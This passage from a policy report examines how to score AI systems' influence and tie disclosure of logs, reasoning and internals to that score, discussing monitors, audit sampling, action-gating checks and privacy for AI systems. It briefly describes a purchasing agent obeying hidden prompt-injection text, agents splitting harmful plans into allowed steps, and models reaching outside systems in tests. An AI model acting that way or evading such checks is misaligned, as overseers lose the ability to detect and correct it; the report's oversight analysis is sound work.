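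In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. They argue that requiring developers to register a model doesn't take the careful measure of risk that banning certain uses does, because the worst result of setting the threshold too low is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves, they think compute and cost may be the only workable proxies.

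The argument is convincing for rules that make companies publish documents. It is weaker for a rule that gives outsiders access to a system's reasoning if that system has a privacy interest, since a mistake would then harm the system as well as inconvenience its developer. A false alarm would do less damage if crossing the threshold led only to an assessment of the system's influence, and the system kept its privacy until the assessment was complete.

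A filter can also miss models that need closer inspection. This is a worse error than flagging a model needlessly, because the filter saves work by exempting every model below its threshold from that inspection. For this reason, the EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel alert regulators to models below the threshold that may pose systemic risk.

### Thresholds on the developer, the cost, the model or the impact

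Compute is one of several possible criteria. Bommasani and colleagues divide thresholds into four types and give an example of each from another area of law:

| Type | Possible measure for AI | Example from another area | When it is known for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with 10 or fewer employees need not keep certain injury records | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute or money spent | Plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Estimated before training |
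| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The Digital Services Act's 45 million monthly users | After release |

They recommend choosing what to measure based on the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue, one meant to prevent cyberattacks could use tests of models' hacking ability, and one aimed at large-scale disruption could use measures of impact. By this reasoning, a rule about influence should use an impact threshold. However, the developer of an open model may not know who uses it, so regulators would need another way to monitor the market.

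Training cost is the obvious alternative to compute within the second type. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Bommasani and colleagues think compute may be the better choice, because costs are hard to compare across developers. Two companies could do identical training runs and report different costs if one owned its chips and the other rented them.

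In a 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on a developer's general size, such as headcount. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also small by some conventional measures at the time. A size threshold could miss companies like these while including a huge retailer that was only trying out AI.

Entity-based regulation applies to a company as a whole, whether or not any particular model passes a size threshold. Banking law already works this way. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely, regardless of the size of any single loan. An AI version could apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI development exceeds a certain amount, and would cover all their models, their security and their internal use of AI.

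Under this approach, a developer could not escape the rule by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones or by moving its spending from training to inference. The rule would also cover the hypothetical research agent, which has no customers but may help to design every later model the laboratory releases. Using AI spending as the measure would exclude the retailer that is only experimenting. But a small company that distilled a powerful model cheaply would remain outside the rule.

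SB 53 and the RAISE Act compromise by using both compute and revenue. The model's compute determines whether a developer is covered, and the company's revenue determines whether it has the additional duties. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor guide to the influence of any one system, since a company may earn most of its money from something else.

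### Training compute as a measure of influence

The ranking of the three invented systems by training compute differs sharply from their ranking by audience. Suppose their models have these sizes:

| System | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | EU only |
| Purchasing agent | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | None |
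| Research agent | 1 trillion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^26 | EU, California and New York |

The chat assistant has 100 million users, but its model would fall below both state thresholds. The purchasing agent would stay below every threshold even if its company raised its spending limit from 2 million to 200 million dollars a month. The research agent ranks first, which may be right if its work shapes later models. However, the formula does not measure that work, and it would give the same score to an identical model that the laboratory had never used.

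Training compute is fixed when training ends, while influence can change every day. If the chat assistant lost all its users to a rival, its influence would fall to almost nothing, but its training compute would still be 1.8 × 10^25. Its training compute would also stay the same if the model later gained influence by becoming the main source of medical advice in a country with few doctors.

Training compute is also the same for every copy of a model. One copy may write birthday poems while another, with a bank's credentials, approves mortgages. A rule based on compute would treat the two alike, although only the second can prevent someone from buying a house. The poem-writing copy would therefore face disclosure requirements that its use does not warrant.

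Compute does better on the other tests for a usable measure. Unlike most candidates, it describes the model more than its operator, and people can estimate it without reading the system's reasoning or its users' messages. Regulators can also know it before release. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but not to decide how much of a particular copy's reasoning other people may read.

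## Combining the measures into one scale

The hypothetical research agent ranks first by training compute, the chat assistant by number of users, and the purchasing agent by spending limit. To combine these measures into a single score, as a school does with marks in different subjects, someone has to decide how much each measure counts. That decision can change the ranking even when nobody disputes the measurements.

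### Four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four real systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal, through breaking a large goal into many parts, to generating new goals. Generality ranges from a single task to every kind of thinking humans do. The systems are old, so their grades are useful here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

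| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum | Sum with generality doubled | Sum with generality tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Waymo (drives a car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Claude equals AlphaGo on autonomy and scores higher on every other measure, so no choice of weights can put AlphaGo ahead. This relation is called dominance. Claude also dominates ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one measure. Dominance is therefore only a partial order, meaning it doesn't rank every pair.

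Waymo and Claude are an unranked pair. Waymo is one grade higher on autonomy and on efficacy, Claude is one grade higher on generality, and they tie on goal complexity. Waymo has the higher total whenever the weights on autonomy and efficacy add up to more than the weight on generality. With equal weights, Waymo leads by 14 to 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18. Someone worried about road accidents could reasonably choose equal weights, and someone worried about problems that spread from one industry to another could reasonably count generality triple.

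Leaving out a dimension is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey of agents around five dimensions that don't include generality: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). If the table above left out generality, Waymo would dominate Claude and there would be no argument about weights.

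### Why the grades don't add up

The grades are ordinal, so any other numbers in the same order would represent them equally well. For example, a system at generality grade 2 handles one family of related tasks, and a system at grade 3 handles several unrelated ones. If we think that is a big step and score grade 3 as 5, Claude's sum rises to 15 and exceeds Waymo's, even though the weights haven't changed.

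Multiplying the grades has the same problem. With the original numbers, Waymo's product is 128 and Claude's is 108, but writing 5 for the higher grade raises Claude's to 180. Taking each system's highest or lowest grade avoids arithmetic but still assumes, without any basis in the definitions, that grades on different scales match, so that a 3 for autonomy is as high as a 3 for generality.

A lookup table is a more honest way to combine the measures than an equation, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix is already a table of this kind. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating the severity of software flaws, has moved in the same direction. Version 3 used an equation, and NIST (2022) tested whether its results matched the opinions of the experts who maintain the standard. For version 4, experts compared groups of similar flaws and ranked them by severity.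 CERT/CC, a software security organisation, models the resulting score as a decision table that turns grades into a rating.

A table for all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, with six grades each, would have 1,296 rows. A panel would have to group the rows, and its ratings would still be value judgements, but anyone could look up a row and dispute its rating. Matching expert opinion also wouldn't show that a rating is correct, because experts who have never seen an experiment on persuasion could all agree on the wrong rating for a chat assistant.

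### Averages, weakest links and strongest links

Even with scores that have equal steps, the type of average matters. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied a family of averages to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of cognition, such as mathematics and memory:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p is 1. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. The result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. GPT-5 gets 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati prefers the average over all values of p from −1 to 1, which is 24% for GPT-5.

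The 16% depends on how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a millionth. Using a thousandth instead would roughly double the result.

Fourati penalises low scores because a mind that cannot remember anything is not generally intelligent, however good it is at mathematics. By contrast, one strong channel is enough to make a system influential, so its highest score should count for more than its lowest. The chat assistant has no permissions and no money, so a geometric mean that included them would give it zero, even with 100 million users. But using only the highest score would rate a system with considerable influence through five channels the same as a system with that much influence through one.

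Multiplication makes sense for steps in a single causal chain, where a zero at any step makes the result zero. The estimate of how many votes the chat assistant could change is one example. Separate channels, such as advice and spending, should be added if they have a common unit. A formula that multiplies users by dollars treats two separate channels as steps in one chain.

Tibebu and Shemtaga use both a weighted sum and a product, which rank two agents in their hypothetical hospital in opposite orders. The sum covers four kinds of autonomy and gives a diagnostic agent 0.605 and an agent that allocates resources 0.560. For their main theorem, they multiply just two of the four, executive autonomy (how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve) and epistemic autonomy (how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's). The product ranks the allocator higher, at 0.80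 × 0.40 = 0.32, compared with 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 for the diagnostic agent.

This product has a definite meaning because it combines proportions instead of grades. It is the share of an agent's behaviour that both comes from its own policy and rests on beliefs that others cannot see. To interpret it this way, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of a policy aligned with humans and an independent one, and that the two kinds of autonomy are independent of each other. The diagnostic agent's share would be 0.30 if the two kinds of autonomy overlapped as much as possible and 0.15 if they overlapped as little as possible.

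Tibebu and Shemtaga then take the lowest product among the AI agents that are in feedback loops with humans. They prove that if this product is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest loop (0.667 for three members), then for some outcomes nobody can divide all the responsibility among individuals without holding someone responsible for more than they could foresee. The proof assumes that the feedback settles into one stable state, and that an agent can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some effect on that outcome. Tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems agreed with the theorem, but they don't show whether real systems meet its assumptions.

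Measurement would have to be very accurate. A hypothetical group of trading agents scores 0.621, just under the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that an error in each component can produce up to twice that error in the product, so errors of 0.023 in the components could be enough to put the group on the wrong side of the limit.

A transparency rule based on the product could also undo itself, because showing a supervisor what an agent believes lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy. Suppose a high score required the diagnostic agent to show its reasoning to its supervisor, and its epistemic autonomy fell from 0.85 to 0.40 as a result. The product would fall from 0.255 to 0.12, which might be low enough for the rule to stop requiring disclosure.

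### Lessons from rankings of countries

Economists have argued about such scores for decades, because governments and international bodies use them to rank countries by competitiveness, sustainability and much else. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a count of more than 160 such indices and describes two camps. One would publish only the separate indicators, because it considers the weights arbitrary. The other thinks a single number can capture something real and is very useful for getting the attention of the press and policymakers.

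The second argument is weaker for a disclosure rule than for a ranking, because a regulator doesn't need a single score to notice the systems it regulates. Under a disclosure rule, a misleading score would also impose duties on the wrong companies, in addition to misinforming readers.

Giving every measure equal weight is still a choice of weights. The OECD warns that equal weights can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters. They can also lead to double counting when measures overlap. For example, if an index of AI influence gave equal weight to autonomy level, running time, number of consecutive actions and number of users, autonomy would make up three quarters of it, because the first three measures all reflect autonomy.

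Index developers often remove closely correlated measures, but correlation alone doesn't show that two measures are redundant. In one European index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the OECD leaves open whether they measure one thing or two. It is also unclear whether training compute and time horizon measure one thing or two.

The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that an index can still be valid if its makers explain every choice and test how much the results depend on it. Seth (2021), in *Weights, Robustness & Composite Indicators*, formalizes this test as whether a country that scores at least as high as another at the initial weights still does so at other weights. If every possible weighting is allowed, the ranking is certain to hold only when the first country scores at least as high on every component. *Composite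 indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* therefore proposes a method for choosing which alternative weights to test.

With an agreed range for the weights, the panel can rank some pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Suppose everyone agrees that each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions should get between 20% and 30% of the total weight. Waymo then always scores higher than Claude, because autonomy and efficacy together get at least 40% and generality gets at most 30%. If the agreed range is 10% to 40%, Claude can score higher than Waymo, but Waymo still always scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5. These results hold only for the original numbering of the grades, so the panel would have to agree on the numbering too.

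### Ranking the invented systems

The table ranks the three invented systems on six of the measures, with 1 as the highest. The laboratory's researchers count as the research agent's users. The chat assistant and the research agent share second place for spending because neither has a budget.

| Measure | Chat assistant | Purchasing agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level (Feng and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
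| Longest time without a human | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Time horizon of the model | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Spending limit | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Number of users | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Training compute | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total (lower means more influential) | 13.5 | 12 | 10.5 |

The research agent ranks first only because the table includes two measures related to capability, time horizon and training compute. Without them, the purchasing agent ranks first with a rank total of 6, ahead of the research agent with 8.5 and the chat assistant with 9.5. With all six measures included, the chat assistant would rank first only if the number of users counted more than four times as much as each of the other measures.

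Adding up ranks also means that a new entry can change which system comes first, even when the existing systems stay the same. Suppose a regulator adds a second purchasing agent to the list, with the same autonomy level and number of users as the first but half the budget, half the running time and a smaller, less capable model. The original purchasing agent's total rises to 13 and the research agent's to 13.5, so the original purchasing agent is now first.

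Using the actual quantities would avoid this, but someone has to convert users, dollars and hours to a common scale. If 100 million users count as 1 and a single user as 0, the research agent's 300 users come to 0.000003 on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is an equal step, they come to 0.31.

The ranking of these three systems depends on how the measures are weighted, because the chat assistant scores highest on users, the purchasing agent on money and the research agent on compute. Under any weighting, though, a system ranks above a smaller version of itself, such as the purchasing agent with half its spending limit. A rule that exempted every system with a low score on one chosen measure would exempt at least one of the three that scores highest on another.

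### What gets the score

So far, this report has treated each system as a single thing with a single score. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a story, set in 2030, in which this assumption fails. Someone lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on another company's model, and works with a group of small, cheap agents and the Alexa device that runs the house. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which of the eighteen Claudes approved the connection, or whether they were one agent or eighteen.

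A score could apply to one copy of a model, to one deployment, or to every copy in all deployments. For the chat assistant, the score could be based on one user at a time, its 100 million users, or 150 million users if other companies' products use the same model and have another 50 million.

The deployment is the best basic unit for measuring influence. Removing one copy of the chat assistant makes no difference, since another copy takes over the conversation. But if the whole deployment were removed, 100 million people would go elsewhere, and a regulator can at least try to estimate what they would do.

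A second total, for the model across all its deployments, is still necessary. If 500 companies each let the same purchasing agent spend 2 million dollars a month, each deployment looks small, but a flaw in the model could affect 12 billion dollars of spending a year. Separate scores for copies would matter mainly if each copy turned out to have its own privacy interest.

Scores also go out of date, since an agent's profile changes with its tools and setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open when such changes make it a different agent, but they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

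Splitting an agent shows why the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the company replaces its purchasing agent with 20 agents that share the work equally, and a regulator scores them by multiplying the monthly limit by the number of orders in a row:

| | One agent | Each of the 20 | The 20 added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly limit | $2 million | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Orders in a row | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
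| Limit × orders | 20 billion | 50 million | 1 billion |

Each new agent scores one four-hundredth as much as the original, and their scores add up to a twentieth of the original, although the company's purchases have not changed. If the regulator totals the money and the orders separately across the agents and then multiplies the two totals, the score stays at 20 billion. Any combined scale should therefore add up the raw quantities for a deployment before converting them to grades or multiplying them.

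The regulator also has to know which agents belong together. Arbel and colleagues expect people to create many agents to hide who is responsible, as some now do with layers of subsidiaries, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than founding a company. They use "thin" identification to mean connecting each AI action to a human, and "thick" identification to mean the much harder task of sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals.

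Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold money and sign contracts, and its actions would be legally valid only if they carried its digital certificate. A-corps would be convenient units for a regulator to score, and because their owners would be named, the regulator could combine those with the same owner. Arbel and colleagues also predict that the AI systems running an A-corp would share control only with systems that had the same goals, because otherwise they would risk losing its resources. This prediction is much more speculative, but thin identification alone would stop most splitting.

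### Whose influence it is

When a company tells its AI purchasing agent to cut costs and the agent drops a local supplier, one can say that the company did it, because the company chose the goal, provided the money and could have stopped the agent. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when AI systems cause benefits or injuries. Attributing the agent's actions to the company is also useful in practice because it prevents the company from blaming its software.

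On the other side, Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents already make many decisions that no human thinks of, reviews or approves, and that people use agents precisely to avoid making these decisions. How an agent interprets its instructions also depends on training that neither the company nor the developer fully controls. They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. The law may sometimes hold the employer liable, but it would be perverse if it could never hold the employee liable. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. It does require their goals to be stable enough for penalties to work, which is uncertain for current agents.

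Experiments could help divide the credit. Suppose a company changes its goal from low prices to fast delivery, brings in the purchasing agent at the same time, and moves 4 million dollars of orders to new suppliers. A trial shows that a human buyer with the new goal would have moved 2 million, and the agent with the old goal would have moved nothing. The company would therefore have moved 2 million dollars less without the agent and 4 million less without the new goal. These effects add up to 6 million, more than the total.

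Tibebu and Shemtaga prove a related result for feedback loops, where the effects of individuals can add up to less than the whole. They suggest giving responsibility to groups, possibly using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join. In the example, the new goal adds 2 million if it comes first and 4 million if it comes second, so the company gets 3 million. The agent adds nothing if first and 2 million if second, so it gets 1 million. The shares now add up to 4 million only because the method is designed to ensure this.

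For duties that fall on the company, the full influence of 4 million is the right figure, because the public has the same interest in knowing about the change whoever caused it. If the rule would also reduce the agent's own privacy, 1 million is fairer, because the rest depends on a goal the agent did not set.

### When the score has consequences

If a high score brings duties, companies have a reason to lower it, and the easiest way to do so depends on the formula. The OECD notes that a geometric mean gives countries more reason to improve their weakest areas, since gains there raise the total most. In an influence score, the same effect rewards operators for reducing a score that is already low and hardly matters. Suppose an agent scores 80 for money, 80 for autonomy and 5 for users. Cutting the users score from 5 to 1 lowers the geometric mean from 32 to 19, but the ordinary average only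 from 55 to 54. If the scale uses only the highest score, the operator must reduce both money and autonomy to lower the result.

Formulas that use the minimum are even easier to exploit. For example, a loop might have one human trader and two AI agents that each score 0.7 on Tibebu and Shemtaga's product, above the limit of 0.667. The firm could add a third AI agent that only reformats messages and scores 0.05. The minimum would fall to 0.05 and the limit would rise to 0.75, while the other two agents traded as before.

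Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to game, but then nobody could check the weights, and openness is the main defence of composite scores. It would be better to use quantities that a company cannot easily misreport, such as payments recorded by its bank. Regulators could also revise the weights as companies adapt. The OECD recommends changing weights over time when the aim is to set priorities, although this makes it harder to compare a system's scores from year to year.

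If AI systems with little influence ever gained real privacy, some companies would want their systems to score higher. A developer that wanted to keep reading its agent's reasoning could give the agent a large spending limit that the agent never used. On a scale based on permissions, the agent would count as powerful and lose its privacy. Basing the score on the money the agent actually spent would prevent this.

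## Deciding what a given level of influence would open to inspection

Even with a perfect influence score, a regulator would still have to decide what inspectors may read at each level and who the inspectors should be. Those decisions would affect users, companies, and any AI system with an interest in privacy.

### What can be opened, and to whom

A regulator could inspect an AI system at roughly four layers: public documentation of its purpose, tools and permissions; its action logs; its written reasoning; and its internals. Each layer is probably more intrusive for the system than the one before, much as an employer intrudes more by reading an employee's sent mail than her job description, and more still by reading her diary.

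The order can differ for users. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out where agents are in use and what they are doing.

An agent identifier is a label on an AI agent's output, such as a line in a request the agent sends to a bank. The least intrusive identifiers show only that an AI agent was involved. Others can identify a particular agent and come with an "agent card", which might list the agent's tools, permissions and test results, and even its user's name and the goal the user gave it.

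Real-time monitoring uses software to check an agent's actions as they happen and flag or stop the suspicious ones. It can look at everything without storing anything, just as a filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message without keeping the chat. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud providers already let certain customers use language models without logs, on condition that software monitored for abuse. But monitoring catches only what software can detect immediately. A slight bias in a hiring agent, for example, may go unnoticed until someone compares years of decisions, which requires logs.

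Activity logs range from brief summaries to a full record of an agent's behaviour, including its reasoning. More detail helps investigators but exposes more about users. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of the things people do, information about the agents will amount to information about their users, and the company running the agents will hold most of it. That company or a government could abuse it. The hypothetical purchasing agent's log would also expose outsiders, because it contains 4,000 emails a month to suppliers' staff, who never agreed to deal with an AI system.

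Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access by granularity and by quantity. A reader could see only totals, records without names, or records with names, and could see all the records or only a few specific ones that they have a compelling reason to see. The US commodity trading regulator already does something similar by collecting identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold.

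The following table illustrates one way a disclosure rule could combine the layers and the readers. Each level adds to the ones above it.

| Level | Developer or operator | Independent auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alerts from automatic monitoring | Nothing, unless there is an incident | A notice that an AI system is in use |
| 2 | Action logs | Action logs without names | Purpose, tools and permissions |
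| 3 | Written reasoning | Written reasoning for a sample of actions | Totals from the logs |
| 4 | Internals | Internals, to answer specific questions | The auditor's findings |

AI privacy would make a practical difference in the first column, because developers can usually read everything their systems produce. The public does not read reasoning or internals directly at any level, mainly because they may contain information about users.

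The scheme would be hard to apply to models that people download and run themselves, because no company in the middle keeps logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers of computing power could at least notice very large deployments of these models.

### Canada's four levels

The Canadian government already uses a score to set disclosure duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines administrative decisions as those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

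The department in charge of a project completes an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that the questionnaire's weighted questions cover factors such as system design, algorithm, data, decision type and impact. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the project at one of four impact levels, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level reflects a decision's effects on ecosystems and people's economic interests, among other things, as well as how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed.

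The level then determines the duties. Departments must tell people in plain language that an automated system will make all or part of a decision, and afterwards give them a meaningful explanation of how and why it was made, with details that depend on the level. Projects at levels II, III and IV must also undergo peer review. Under the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, a level I system that only made recommendations would have required no explanation, while at level IV the department's website would have had to describe the system's role in the decision, its training data and the criteria it used.

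According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the changes extended the directive to internal uses, such as hiring and security screening, and required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch.

In a rule for AI influence, it would be worth copying the provision that the measures a level requires do not lower that level, even if they make the system safer. Without it, complying with the rule could lower a system's level and so remove the requirement to comply, as in the earlier example of the diagnostic agent whose score fell because its supervisor had started reading its reasoning.

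One weakness of the scoring is that departments answer the questionnaire about their own projects. A department that wrongly puts a project at level I also avoids the peer review that might have caught the mistake. Publishing the assessments helps only if outsiders can find and judge them.

This seems to have been difficult. In the first round of consultation on the directive's third review, participants asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find. They also asked it to examine whether the existing requirements worked. In the second round, which drew 17 written submissions, participants asked for open data on whether institutions were complying. The Secretariat left the scoring method and the adequacy of measures for low-impact projects to future reviews. The requests don't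 show how many departments break the rules, but the request for compliance data suggests that good data was hard to get.

Canada's directive is therefore a precedent for turning a score into duties, but not for AI privacy, because it binds government departments and gives the systems no privacy at any level. If a project drops from level III to level I, the department has fewer duties, but its staff can read as much of the system's workings as before.

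### Steps, slopes and a scoring error

Four levels are easy to understand, but a small scoring error near a boundary can greatly change what is open to inspection. Suppose a regulator scores influence from 0 to 100, and each of the four levels in the table above covers a quarter of the scale. If the purchasing agent should score 52 but the regulator slightly underestimates its influence and gives it 49, it is placed in level 2 instead of level 3.

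Suppose also that in 20 of the month's 10,000 orders, the agent chose a supplier because hidden text on the supplier's website told it to. The action log shows 20 ordinary orders at ordinary prices, but the written reasoning mentions the instruction. At level 3, an auditor reads the reasoning behind a random 5% of orders. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 64%

At level 2, the auditor doesn't read any reasoning, so the chance is zero. An error of three points has hidden the problem completely.

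A score that is too high can also do harm near the next boundary. If the agent should score 74 and the regulator gives it 77, it is placed at level 4 instead of level 3. The auditor could then examine its internals, which might reveal the highest price the company would accept from each supplier. If the auditor leaked these prices, the company couldn't make them secret again. If the agent had a privacy interest, the inspection would have overridden it for no good reason. Correcting the score later wouldn't undo the exposure, whereas a score that is too low does damage only until someone corrects it.

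These errors would matter less if access increased continuously with the score. For example, the auditor could read the reasoning behind a percentage of orders equal to one-tenth of the score. The auditor would then read 5.2% at the correct score of 52, with a 66% chance of finding the problem. At the incorrect score of 49, the auditor would read 4.9% and the chance would be 63%.

However, a slope based on percentages works badly for very large systems. If each of the chat assistant's 100 million users had one conversation a day and the assistant scored 40, auditors would be entitled to read 4 million conversations a day, far more than they would need. An auditor who reads about 300 random conversations has a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100, whether the total is 10,000 or 100 million. A rule should therefore set the number of records to open rather than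 a percentage, and that number could rise gradually with the score.

The kind of access has to change in steps, because an auditor either sees written reasoning or doesn't, but the number of records can increase gradually. Chan and colleagues call these two dimensions granularity and quantity. If each new kind of access started with very few records, a mistake at the boundary would be much less serious.

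### When influence falls again

Suppose a company cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from 2 million to 50,000 dollars a month. If the agent's influence level fell immediately, the company could lower the limit just before an audit and raise it the following week. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by releasing a service from its extra duties only after a full year below 45 million users. An influence rule could use a similar delay, which would also stop a system near a boundary from changing levels every month.

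Canada's directive requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. It makes sense to reassess an agent when its spending limit is lowered, but the new assessment shouldn't restrict access to older records. What an inspector can read about an action should depend on the agent's influence when it acted. The 500,000-dollar contract that the agent signed when it had more power may bind the company for years. Chan and colleagues note that logs may have to outlast the agent because some of its effects appear late, and that investigators may need to combine two agents' logs if one continues the other's work.

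Once inspected, the agent's weights could not become private again, though its later reasoning could. If the weights hold something like a system's standing beliefs, as Chalmers suggests, an inspector who has examined them knows a good deal about any later copy of the model. This is a reason to open weights and internals last, and only for specific questions. A digital inspector that forgot everything except its findings, as Bostrom and Shulman imagine, would also help.

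### Roles and single actions as triggers

A regulator could avoid scoring influence by tying disclosure to a system's role, as financial disclosure law does for officials. Any system that approves loans or trades shares would have certain disclosure duties from its first day. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents in financial trading might need to be monitored at least as strictly as human traders. Canada's directive also begins with a system's role, since its scoring applies only to systems that take part in administrative decisions.

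Roles are much easier to check than influence, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't have a definite role, because it may give medical advice in one conversation and proofread an essay in the next. A role also covers both trivial and important work. If buying for a company counted as a high-influence role, an AI purchasing agent would have to disclose its reasoning even when it ordered paper clips.

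The other possible trigger is a single action. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) argues in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that institutions have long controlled doctors, judges and financial officers by demanding evidence when they act, without monitoring how they think. In this model, an AI agent can plan freely but has no authority to carry out certain high-risk actions itself.

If signing a supply contract were one of these actions, the purchasing agent would first declare that it planned to sign. A program called the hub would issue a one-time code for that contract and list the evidence required. The agent would then collect signed statements from independent sources. The company's accounts system might confirm that the money was available, and a business register that the supplier existed. Each statement would include the code and an expiry time, so the agent couldn't reuse it for another contract.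 The agent also couldn't forge a statement, because it wouldn't have the source's digital key. The hub would check the statements against fixed rules, refuse the contract if anything was missing, and record its decision in a log that is hard to alter without detection.

Salfeld-Nebgen built a working example of the hub. In one of his illustrations, an AI system prescribes a controlled drug, and the hub needs separate confirmation of the patient's record, the absence of dangerous interactions and a valid licence.

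This approach would preserve the most AI privacy, because nobody reads the agent's reasoning. But someone has to decide which actions count as high-risk, and the sources have to be honest and well protected. The checks also take too long for routine work, so the 20 orders for the dishonest supplier, at about 200 dollars each, would probably go through unchecked. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. The checks wouldn't cover the chat assistant at all, since a hub could hardly hold back advice.

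Monitoring totals would cover part of this gap. Chan and colleagues propose that real-time monitoring could flag an agent when it gains significant influence, for example by spending above a certain amount, using a lot of computing power or running many other agents. The operator could then pause the agent until the user approves, as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud.

The two approaches can also work together. When an action crosses a threshold, inspectors could read only the reasoning that led to it. They could see why the purchasing agent signed its large contract, for example, but not why it ordered paper clips. This seems better than opening all of an agent's reasoning because of its role, although it may be hard to say where the reasoning about a contract begins if the agent has been comparing suppliers for weeks.

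### Objections to tying privacy to influence

A system with little measured influence can still be dangerous. The models that reached real outside systems during tests in 2026 had no customers, and a score based on users or spending would have ranked them near the bottom before that happened. Granting such systems privacy could hide early signs of trouble.

A regulator could reply by keeping automatic monitoring at every level, as in the table above, and by moving highly capable models up a level regardless of their influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) supports part of the original idea, observing that the potential harm from an agent grows with its access and with the stakes of its task. Still, the reply gives up a good deal of privacy, since a system at level 1 would have privacy from people most of the time but never from software. This limited privacy is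 probably as much as anyone should grant while no current system has been shown to have an interest in going unread.

Another objection is that intrusion may hurt a powerful mind as much as a weak one. If having its thoughts read distresses an AI system, having 100 million users does not reduce that distress. Defenders of the rule can accept this, because they weigh the harm against benefits to humans, which can grow with influence even if the harm stays the same.

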